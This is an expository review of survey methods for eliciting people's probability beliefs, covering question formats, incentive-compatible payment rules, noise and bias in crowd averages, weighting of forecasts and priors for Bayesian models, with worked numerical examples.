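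Copying a visible picture tests how well people enter a distribution, but not whether an interface helps them work out what they believe. The temperature question can't settle that either, because there are no known beliefs to check the answers against. Crosetto and De Haan name Distribution Builder, the balls-and-buttons format that did slightly better than sliders in Hu and Simmons's studies, as the main competitor missing from their comparison. Placing 100 balls one click at a time would be slow with a 15-second limit, though surveys rarely have one.

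### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

The choice of question also affects how long people take. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and two colleagues used a probability wheel to compare two kinds of question. Participants looked either for the value that matched a fixed probability or for the probability that matched a fixed value. Fixing the value was slightly quicker and more accurate.

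Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that the accuracy result contradicts earlier work by Murphy and Winkler. They are more confident that people find fixed intervals easier, and they recommend fixed intervals for industry experts who may not know what a quantile is.

Fixed-value questions were also the quickest format in Leemann and colleagues' study but the least accurate, and their thresholds often lay far out in the tails. The format seems to be quick across studies, but its accuracy depends on where the researcher puts the thresholds.

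### How a payment rule rewards honesty

Economists often pay people for accurate answers, hoping that they will think harder and report what they really believe. But the most obvious payment rule encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose a survey pays Maria one cent for each percentage point she placed on the outcome that occurs. She believes there is an 80% chance that inflation will be 4% or less. If she says 80%, she expects to earn 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents. If she says 100%, she expects to earn 80 cents.

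The binarized scoring rule, a popular alternative, offers one fixed prize, and a respondent's answer changes only her chance of winning it. Suppose she believes there is an 80% chance that inflation will be 4% or less. The computer draws two random whole numbers from 0 to 100. If inflation is 4% or less, she wins if her answer is at least as high as one or both of the numbers. If inflation is above 4%, she wins if her answer is lower than one or both of them. If she answers 80%, she has about an 84% chance of the prize. If she answers 60% or 100%, her chance falls to about 80%. Because there is only one prize, a cautious person has no reason to shade her answer to avoid a small payout.

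In another common method, which economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, the computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is no higher than Maria's answer, she gets a bet that wins the prize if inflation is 4% or less. If it is higher, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Suppose she thinks her bet has an 80% chance of winning. If she answers 60% and the computer draws 70, she gets a lottery with a 70% chance, although she would rather have the bet. If she answers 95% and the computer draws 90, she gets the bet and misses a better lottery. Only an answer of 80% avoids both mistakes.

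Neither rule penalizes small errors much. Under the binarized rule, an answer that is 20 points off lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and one that is 5 points off lowers it by a quarter of a point. With a prize of 40 cents, the larger error costs 1.6 cents on average. Respondents also have to understand strange instructions before these weak incentives can affect their answers.

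### Paying for a range

The rules above reward a single probability. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, reward a range with a rule that takes one paragraph to explain. People earn nothing if the true value falls outside their range, and if it falls inside, they earn more the narrower the range is. If W is the width of the range and the scale runs from a to b, then

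payment = (1 − W/(b − a))^g

where g = (1 − γ)/γ and the researcher chooses γ, the least probability that the range should contain. With γ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the payment falls in a straight line as the range widens.

The commuter placed 100 balls on a scale from 10 to 60 minutes. By that distribution, a range of 20 to 25 minutes has a 34% chance of being right and would then earn 90% of the maximum, so it earns 31% on average. The best range is 15 to 30 minutes, which has a 78% chance of being right and would then earn 70%, or 55% on average. Widening it to 15 to 35 minutes lowers the average to 52%.

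Her best range contains 78% of her probability, above the 50% the rule guarantees. If the researcher set γ at 0.8, her best range would be 15 to 40 minutes and contain 92%. Cautious people choose even wider ranges. The researcher therefore knows that the range contains the most likely values but not how much probability it contains. Fitting a normal curve to the range of 15 to 30 minutes would give a standard deviation of 11.1 minutes if the researcher treated it as a 50% range, and 6.1 minutes if the researcher treated it as a 78% range. Her histogram has a standard deviation of 7.9 minutes.

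Schlag and van der Weele report a test in a laboratory game where two players each chose a number from 110 to 170 and did best if their numbers matched. Each player also gave a range for the other's choice and, if the range contained it, earned 15% of the difference between 60 and the range's width. In the first round, the 64 participants' ranges averaged about 18 points wide. When an extra incentive pushed choices upwards, the ranges moved up too, and the average range contained the most common choice both with and without the incentive. Everyone in this test was offered payment for their range, so we can't tell from it whether payment helped.

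### Three guesses with unequal penalties

In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) elicit quartiles without mentioning probability. They ask for three guesses of the same number, each with different penalties for error. For one guess, an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate of the same size. For another, the two cost the same, and for the last, the overestimate costs three times as much.

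Suppose the commuter loses three cents for each minute she underestimates and one cent for each minute she overestimates. Raising her guess by a minute saves her three cents if the journey is longer than her guess and loses her one cent if it is shorter. On average, raising it saves her money until a shorter journey is three times as likely as a longer one. That point is her upper quartile, which is 28.4 minutes according to her histogram. The other two guesses would be her median, 22.9 minutes, and her lower quartile, 19.1 minutes.

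In a laboratory in Frankfurt, 282 students either used this method or typed probabilities for four fixed intervals. They judged five quantities, including the sum of ten dice and the number of dots on a screen, before and after receiving extra information. On the first question, typing probabilities took 96 seconds on average, and guessing took 25% less time. By the last question, typing probabilities took 47 seconds and guessing was 11% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

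The students who gave probabilities had to type four numbers, while those who made guesses typed three. On the first question, both groups took about 24 seconds per number. Eyting and Schmidt doubt that the extra number explains the whole difference in time, because the gap shrank with practice, but the figures fit that explanation well. The students who made guesses reported feeling less insecure and more content.

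Before the extra information, the guesses and the probabilities were about equally accurate, except for the dots, where the guesses were worse. After strong information, the guesses improved more than the probabilities did. This difference was clear for the upper quartile, weaker for the median and not significant for the lower quartile. The students also had to choose between a fixed sum and one that depended on the outcome. After strong information, these choices agreed with the guesses more often than with the probabilities.

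The fixed intervals may have limited how well people did. In a separate test, 45 participants judged a display of 225 dots using different intervals. Moving the intervals up by 50 raised the average estimate by about 40, and halving their width cut the standard deviation by about 11 dots. Encouragingly, the guesses avoid this problem, but more than half of the students had taken a university statistics course, and someone without one might have trouble working out what to say "if overestimation is three times less costly".

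### Choosing between bets

Leo and Stelnicki (2025), in *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs*, make the same criticism and replace the guess with a list of simple choices. Suppose a researcher wants someone's 0.75 quantile for the distance from Los Angeles to San Diego. In each row of the list, the person chooses between a lottery with a 75% chance of paying $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the distance is below a certain figure. The figure starts at 1,000 miles and falls by 100 in each row. Someone who knows the cities are fairly close will choose the bet at first. If she switches to the lottery when the figure reaches 200, her 0.75 quantile is between 200 and 300 miles.

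The computer picks one row at random and pays the respondent according to her choice in that row. Since no choice affects the other rows, she does best by choosing what she prefers in each one.

Methods that narrow a range step by step give people a reason to answer dishonestly when the researcher pays for the answers. Leo and Stelnicki show this for a 2008 procedure by Baillon, which searches for the median by halving a range, much as the midpoint method does. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, someone thinks all values between 10 and 70 are equally likely. If she makes three honest choices and the computer pays for one of them at random, she has about a 65% chance of winning. But if she first bets on a value above 50, which she thinks less likely, the computer asks about higher values next, and she can place two very safe bets. Her chance rises to about 74%. Unpaid surveys don't have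 this problem.

In one experiment, 158 people at Ohio State University judged how many of 20 students had passed a maths test. In about 10 minutes, they completed three 21-row lists for the quartiles and a fourth list for the chance that a randomly chosen student had passed. Only 73% gave usable answers. Nine people always chose the lottery, even when it offered a 75% chance of $10 and the alternative was a certain $10. Nearly all the others who gave unusable answers had only one quartile out of order. Showing the lists in order and blocking impossible answers would prevent such mistakes but would not make people understand the question better.

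The usable answers were more spread out than a simple model predicts. If the students' results are independent and a participant is sure of the pass rate, the number of passes should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. But 44% of participants had a lower quartile below the binomial one and an upper quartile above it. Leo and Stelnicki suggest that these people were also unsure how hard the test was, which is plausible. For nearly a quarter of participants, however, the distribution was close to flat, with quartiles near 5, 10 and 15. Someone would also give those answers by switching a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the list, perhaps out of a habit of dividing lists evenly, similar to the habit of favouring the middle of a scale.

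### Whether payment improves the answers

In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) compared three ways of paying 470 Mechanical Turk workers. A third could win 40 cents under the binarized scoring rule, and a third could win 40 cents under the swap method. The rest received a flat 20 cents for each part of the study, regardless of accuracy. In the first part, participants gave the chances of five events with known probabilities, such as a die showing 6 or less.

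| | Flat fee | Swap method | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about the payment | 16 seconds | 43 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Quiz about the payment | 50 seconds | 113 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Whole study | 703 seconds | 880 seconds | 907 seconds |
| Quiz questions right at first try | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Probabilities exactly right | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

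The two payment rules added about three minutes to the study and did not make the probabilities significantly more accurate. The instructions and quiz alone took more than 90 seconds longer than with the flat fee, about three times the difference between balls and Manski's questions. Quiz scores are only a rough guide to how well participants understood each method, because each group got different questions, but participants also rated the swap method as the hardest to understand.

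In hindsight, the result isn't surprising, because the incentive was small. Only one of the five answers counted towards the prize, so someone who said 60% instead of 80% under the binarized rule lost about a third of a cent on average. Payment can make people try harder, but it can't teach them probability during a survey, and most mistakes came from not knowing the answer. People who had got no more than half of six simple probability questions right beforehand were about 43 percentage points less likely to give the correct probability than the others.

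Burdea and Woon did find that the rules helped people without a college degree. They estimate that attentive participants who had no degree but were good with numbers were 7 percentage points more likely to be exactly right with the swap method than with the flat fee, and 10 points more likely with the binarized rule. For people who had no degree and were poor with numbers, the estimates suggest that the swap method lowered this chance by 3 or 4 points and the binarized rule hardly changed it. After the researchers corrected for testing many combinations, each rule's extra benefit for people without a degree was significant on only one of the two measures of accuracy, so a survey of the public should not count on it.

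The payment rules had a clearer effect on questions without an obvious answer. Participants said how sure they were that certain political and historical statements were true. Under the binarized rule, they answered exactly 50% about 8.5 percentage points less often than with the flat fee, and they were on the correct side of 50% about 9 points more often. The effect was much the same when they judged what other participants knew. Respondents can type 50 to avoid thinking about a question, and the prize seems to have made some of them think about it instead. This matters for percentage questions about unfamiliar subjects, which get many answers of 50%.

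How much the researcher explains about the payment also matters. Burdea and Woon told people that accurate answers gave them the best chance of the bonus but left out the formulas. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) asked participants to report a known probability under the binarized rule. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and the errors leaned towards the middle of the scale. One possible reason is that an answer of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whatever happens, which may appeal to people who dislike risk. So a complete explanation, which economists usually regard as good practice, can make the answers worse.

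Other comparisons mostly agree that complicated payment rules add little. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the research and concluded that complex methods with good theoretical properties do not systematically outperform asking people without payment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon later compared such methods with unpaid questions online. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, they found that the theoretical benefits do not always lead to better data.

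*Reducing cheap talk?* reports two experiments in which people judged how well they would remember something, with and without payment for accuracy. The evidence that payment helped was inconclusive. The researchers chose a simple payment rule, like the one that tempts Maria to say 100%, because people had to make as many as 60 judgements and a proper rule would have been too hard to follow.

Burdea and Woon advise researchers to skip complicated payment rules when the question is easy or familiar, when time is short, or when the survey can't vary what it pays. For harder questions, they think the binarized rule may be worth the trouble because it discourages careless answers of 50%. They also recommend including a few questions that test respondents' skill with numbers. These took about 16 seconds and predicted accuracy much better than the payment rule did.

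## How accurate is accurate enough

A question can get inaccurate answers from individuals and still give a roughly accurate average if some people overstate what they believe and others understate it. This kind of error is noise, and its effect on the average shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Bias pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't reduce it.

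Ellerby and Wagner (2022), in *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?*, found that averaging people's guesses reduced the error for the weight of a jar of sweets but not for the number of yellow sweets in it. They asked 80 people at the University of Nottingham to estimate the weight and the number of sweets of each of four colours. Half marked a point on a scale, and the others drew an ellipse that covered a range. Among those who marked a point, the average person misjudged the weight by about 680 grams, but the average of their guesses was wrong by only about 210 grams. For the 106 yellow sweets, the average person and the average guess were both wrong by 43, and nearly everyone guessed too low. Some sweets were out of sight, and the scale stopped at 120, which left little room for high guesses to balance the low ones.

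### Noise and bias on a fixed budget

Suppose each answer has a bias b and an error spread (standard deviation) s. With n respondents, the expected error of the group's average, as a root mean square, is

expected error = √(b² + s²/n)

In this invented example, a quick question takes 30 seconds and has a spread of 10 and a bias of 1. A slow one takes 120 seconds and has a spread of 6 and no bias.

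| Total respondent time | People, quick question | Expected error, quick | People, slow question | Expected error, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 20 | 2.45 | 5 | 2.68 |
| 1,320 seconds | 44 | 1.81 | 11 | 1.81 |
| 10,800 seconds | 360 | 1.13 | 90 | 0.63 |

With ten minutes of respondent time, the quick question is better because the researcher can ask four times as many people. With three hours, the quick question's noise is almost gone, but its bias would keep its error from falling below 1 however many people answered. The two questions are equally good at 22 minutes.

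This example ignores the time it takes to recruit each respondent and introduce the survey. If that adds just 21 seconds per person, the slow question does better at every budget, because introductions take up a much larger share of the time with the quick one. In the election experiments by Leemann and colleagues, the quickest format saved less than a minute of a survey that took about three minutes, so it would not have left time for many extra respondents.

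The example also treats the whole spread as error, although some of it may be real disagreement. If people's beliefs have a standard deviation of 8, the quick question's spread of 10 combines that disagreement with noise of 6 (8² + 6² = 10²). A slow question with no noise would still have a spread of 8, and would need 4,680 seconds of respondent time to match the quick one. Better questions therefore improve the group's average less when people really disagree.

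### A group's average expectation

A best guess from each of many people is often enough to estimate the group's average. Asking for a range as well seems to do no harm. In the sweets experiment, the midpoints of people's ranges were about as accurate as the single guesses.

Some people guess wildly, which is a reason to use the median of the answers. In *Expectations*, Rothschild (2012) asked 249 people, a mix of American online workers and university students and staff, to estimate quantities such as the calories in fast food and the takings of new films. The median guess was closer to the truth than 76% of individual guesses, and the mean was closer than 63%. The formula above also assumes that errors have a limited spread, but *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* reports that experts' single-number forecasts in several fields had such extreme outliers that adding more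 experts made the combined forecast worse.

Respondents can also share a bias because they have the same information. If Maria's neighbours have all read the same headline about fuel prices, their answers partly reflect that headline. As *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* points out, a simple average then gives too much weight to what everyone knows and too little to what each person knows privately.

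A best guess may also leave out the tail of a skewed belief. After typing a best guess, half of Rothschild's respondents built a distribution. For calories, concert tickets and film takings, the distribution's mean was typically higher than the guess. The mean also predicted the truth better. When Rothschild combined the two, the best estimate put 68% of the weight on the mean and 32% on the guess. But people always built the distribution second, so the gain in accuracy may have come from thinking about the question twice.

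A researcher who has past results can correct a steady bias. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. The average forecast predicted the actual effects well but was too high, so they recommend shrinking the forecasts. A new survey question has no past results on which to base such a correction.

### Differences between groups, and before and after

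A bias that two groups share cancels out of the comparison between them. With 5,400 seconds for each group, the invented quick question gives an expected error in the difference of 1.05, against 1.26 for the slow one. If we leave out recruitment time, the quick question now has the smaller expected error however much time each group gets.

The quick question loses this advantage when the bias differs between the groups. If the bias affects only one group, the quick question's error rises to 1.45.

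The answers must also change when the beliefs do. The quartile question failed this test for spread in the experiments with imaginary elections, so it would be a poor way to tell which of two groups is more uncertain. A range question that understated everyone's uncertainty by a third would be better, because the ratio between the groups would still be right.

Asking the same people twice removes their disagreement, as well as the shared bias, from the change in the average. With 100 people, a disagreement of 8 and noise of 6, the change has an expected error of 0.85, compared with 1.41 if different people answer each time. However, people may remember their first answer and stick to it. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* includes a test of this. Some participants stated their beliefs both before and after seeing a survey result, and others only afterwards. Both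 groups ended up about equally far from what the rules of probability implied. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to use other participants' starting beliefs for the people they had not asked beforehand.

### One person's uncertainty

When the researcher wants to know how unsure Maria is, there are no other respondents to average out her errors. In this case, the expected error is 10 for the invented quick question and 6 for the slow one, so the slow one is worth the extra 90 seconds.

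If people's stated uncertainty is informative, those who give narrower distributions should usually be closer to the truth. Rothschild tested this by randomly assigning respondents to one of two formats after they gave their best guess. In one, they placed 100 chances in nine bins centred on the guess, and the program offered finer bins to anyone who put more than half in one bin. In the other, they rated their confidence on a four-point scale and completed two sentences, "I am 90% sure the answer is greater than" and "I am 90% sure the answer is less than", which make an 80% range.

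For each question, Rothschild ranked people from the narrowest answer (0) to the widest (1), and from the smallest error (0) to the largest (1). The table shows how much the error rank rose, on average, from the narrowest, most certain answer to the widest.

| Measure of uncertainty | Comparing people on the same question | Comparing one person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point confidence rating | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.10 |
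| 80% range | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Distribution in bins | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The confidence rating, the measure that polls usually include, was the least useful. The bins' advantage over the range could be due to chance in the first column, where the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and it nearly disappears in the second column. The width of a person's distribution explained only about 5% of the variation in error ranks, which is too little to tell who is right on a particular question.

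Respondents took an average of 13.1 minutes to answer five questions with the bins and 7.6 minutes with the ranges. Despite the extra time, they were still overprecise with the bins. The true answer fell inside 60% of the 80% ranges they stated and 58% of the 80% ranges calculated from their bins. Rothschild accepts that the range question is the right choice in some surveys with little time or money.

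People's guesses varied more from person to person than their individual distributions implied, which is another sign that they were too sure of themselves. For film takings, the standard deviation of people's guesses was 55% of the average guess, while the typical person's distribution had a standard deviation of 31% of its mean.

The distributions did have some connection with choices, though only hypothetical ones. In one question, respondents imagined driving with little fuel left and having to stop at one of the next three stations. They gave a distribution for the lowest price among the three, and then the highest price they would accept at the first. Among people with the same best guess, those with wider distributions would accept a higher price, as one might expect if they feared that the next station would cost more.

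Balls in bins or Manski's five questions are better for eliciting an individual's whole distribution, judging by experiments with known distributions. A range is enough if a researcher only needs to sort people roughly into more and less certain.

### The chance of an extreme outcome

A small error in the width of a distribution causes a large error in its tails. Suppose someone's belief about inflation follows a normal curve with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points. She then sees a 6.7% chance of inflation above 6%. If she gives a range that is a third too narrow, the researcher will calculate a chance of 1.2%, even though her best guess is right. Surveying more people won't fix this, because most people give ranges that are too narrow.

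Asking directly for the chance of inflation above 6% avoids the need to fit a curve, but people tend to overstate small chances, as they did for the imaginary elections and for burglary. A direct question and a range question may therefore err in opposite directions, and a large gap between their answers is a reason to distrust both.

With bins, the researcher can put a boundary at 6% and several more bins above it, so that the answer doesn't depend on a fitted curve or an open-ended top bin. Twenty balls would be too few to show a chance of 1 or 2%, since each ball would stand for 5%. But several bins above 6% may also suggest to respondents that such high inflation is likely, as the experiments on scales showed. No experiment covered above shows that lay people can report chances this small accurately in any format.

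The result also depends on how the researcher combines people's answers. Suppose two people's inflation forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point, one centred on 2% and the other on 4%. Averaging their probabilities gives a 1.1% chance of inflation above 6%. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on 3%, with a 0.13% chance of inflation above 6%. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution. According to *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, one method can be better in the tails and the other in the centre. Averaging probabilities is the more cautious choice when overlooking a danger would do serious harm, because one worried person's answer still counts.

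### Weighting and pooling individual forecasts

If people with narrower distributions tend to be more accurate, a researcher could give them more weight in the group's forecast. In theory, when errors are independent and everyone knows how large their own errors are likely to be, the best weight for each person is one divided by the square of their standard deviation.

Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin (2015), in *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses*, found a simple way to get such weights. Each person makes two guesses and loses points based on the distance between the truth and the closer guess. Someone who is unsure does better by spreading the guesses out, and if their belief follows a normal curve, the best two guesses are its lower and upper quartiles. The researcher takes the midpoint of the guesses as the person's estimate and the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

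Suppose one person guesses that a screen shows 70 to 90 dots and another guesses 60 to 140. Their midpoints are 80 and 100, and their gaps are 20 and 80. The first person gets 16 times the weight of the second, so the combined estimate is 81 instead of the plain average of 90. Doubling both gaps to correct for overconfidence would not change the relative weights, so overprecision does not distort the weights if everyone has it to the same degree.

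Ugander and colleagues tested weighted two-guess estimates with 200 Mechanical Turk workers, who guessed the number of dots in pictures containing 25 to 250. For pictures with more than 50 dots, these estimates had clearly smaller squared errors than unweighted single guesses. That result excludes 29 people who had run out of points. With them included, the improvement was still significant for the median but not for the mean. Some of the improvement may have come from the second guess rather than the weights, because the comparison changed both.

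Weighting can go badly wrong when some people's certainty is misplaced. Suppose 20 people have gaps of 20 and one careless person types two neighbouring numbers, for a gap of 1. That person gets 95% of the weight. In simulations by Ugander and colleagues, weighting the wrong people more heavily could make the estimate worse than a plain average. Capping the weights can reduce this risk.

Evidence on whether certainty points to the right people is mixed:

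- In the sweets experiment, the width of people's ranges did not predict their errors. In a follow-up by Ellerby and Wagner, 22 people counted penguins in photographs and could win 100 Australian dollars for narrow ranges that contained the true number. This time, wider ranges did go with larger errors. The difference could be due to the prize or to the task, since anyone can count penguins more carefully but nobody can see the hidden sweets.
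- In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. For every 10 points of extra width in a range, the best estimate was about 2.4 points further from the correct answer. But people who gave wider ranges on average were not less accurate on average.
- DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate.

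Rothschild's weighted forecasts clearly beat the median guess in only one of the five categories. For calories, they explained 88% of the variation in the true answers, compared with 59% for the median guess. In the other four categories, the two methods were within 4 percentage points of each other. Rothschild also tuned the weights on the same nine or ten questions per category that he used to test them, so these results overstate the accuracy of the weighted forecasts.

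Past accuracy may be a better basis for weighting people's answers than stated certainty, and the question format affects how well researchers can measure it. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 online respondents forecast quantities such as exchange rates over several surveys. Some questions asked for five quantiles and others for the probabilities of five bins. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 for quantile questions and 0.26 for bin questions. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantile questions, and 17% for bin questions.

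This doesn't show that quantile questions give more accurate distributions. Some respondents typed quantiles in the wrong order, and a person who misunderstands the question every time will have reliably bad scores. That is useful to a researcher choosing whom to trust, who can leave these people out, but it is a disadvantage in a survey that has to represent everyone. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. The test's questions, described in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, also ask for five quantiles. An hour is far too long for an ordinary survey but reasonable for a panel that will make forecasts for months.

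A researcher can also pool everyone's answers without weights. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a group of typically about eight people with relevant experience and about eleven without it forecast cases and deaths. Two weeks ahead, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the median of either group alone. The pooled ranges were still too narrow, and for cases the 50% and 90% ranges contained the outcome only 38% and 69% of the time.

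### A starting distribution for a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model starts with a distribution, called a prior, and updates it as data come in. Some psychologists use the public's beliefs as the prior to explain how people think. For example, listeners take "That watch cost a million dollars" as an exaggeration only because they already have an idea of what watches cost. The model needs the crowd's distribution, which the researcher can collect from one group of people and use to explain another group's behaviour.

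Franke, Dablander and colleagues (2016), in *What does the crowd believe?*, compared three ways of measuring people's beliefs about uncertain quantities. They asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers about eight everyday quantities, including the price of a watch and the length of a commute. For each quantity, participants rated 15 bins with sliders from "impossible" to "extremely likely", gave a single number, and chose the more likely of two bins five times. The ratings did not have to add up to a set total, because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to sum to 100%.

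The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each person's belief is a noisy version of one shared belief, and inferred the shared belief from all three kinds of answer. The plain average of the rescaled sliders came very close to it. This supports averaging the sliders instead of fitting the model, but less strongly than it seems, because the model also used the sliders, and the single numbers may have had little influence on its result.

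The other two tasks also had faults. More than 40% of participants guessed that a cup of coffee from a vending machine was about 150°F, probably because it is a round number. When participants used sliders to estimate how many of 14 marbles thrown into a pool had sunk, they gave similar chances to several low and middle numbers. But when they had to choose between two of these numbers, almost everyone picked the higher one, apparently because it was closer to the most likely answer, that all 14 sank.

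A researcher can also use the fitted model to estimate how many people to ask. If the crowd gives a bin a 20% chance, individuals' probabilities for that bin would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The average of 20 people's answers would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Averaging would not remove any bias from the sliders, such as extra probability in the first bins, and Franke and colleagues had no independent measure of people's beliefs that could reveal it.

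How accurate the prior must be depends on how much data will follow. In the third experiment in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, the pooled prior about mental health in the technology industry was equivalent to having met 30 women, 11 of whom said it often affected their work. The survey of 158 women would move the estimate from 37% to 20%. If the prior had been centred 10 percentage points too high, the final estimate would be about 22%. If it had been centred correctly but half as wide as it should be, the final estimate would be about 26%, because the model would treat the prior as worth 123 women instead of 30. Of these two errors, the overly narrow prior distorts the estimate more. After a survey of 750,000 people, neither error would noticeably change the estimate.

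Models of individuals need more accurate answers than models of a crowd. In the same study's first experiment, only 2 of 50 participants changed their beliefs almost exactly as their own prior and the data implied. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the implied belief was 3.31 for individuals, but 0.11 when the researchers pooled everyone's answers.

### Methods for each use

The table lists the simplest method that the evidence supports for each use, and its main risk.

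| Use | Simplest supported method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A group's average expectation | One best guess from many people, combined with the median | A bias that everyone shares, for example from the scale or the news |
| Differences between groups, or before and after | A best guess and a range, with identical wording each time | A bias that differs between the groups, or answers that barely change when beliefs do |
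| One person's uncertainty | Manski's five questions, or 100 balls in bins | Overprecision, and noise that can't be averaged away |
| The chance of an extreme outcome | Bins with a boundary at the threshold and several bins beyond it | Overstated small chances, and bins that suggest an answer |
| Weighting individual forecasts | No weights at first, then past accuracy, or range width with a cap | Too much weight on people who are confident and wrong |
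| A starting distribution for a Bayesian model | One slider per bin, rescaled for each person and averaged | A distribution that is too narrow and outweighs the data |
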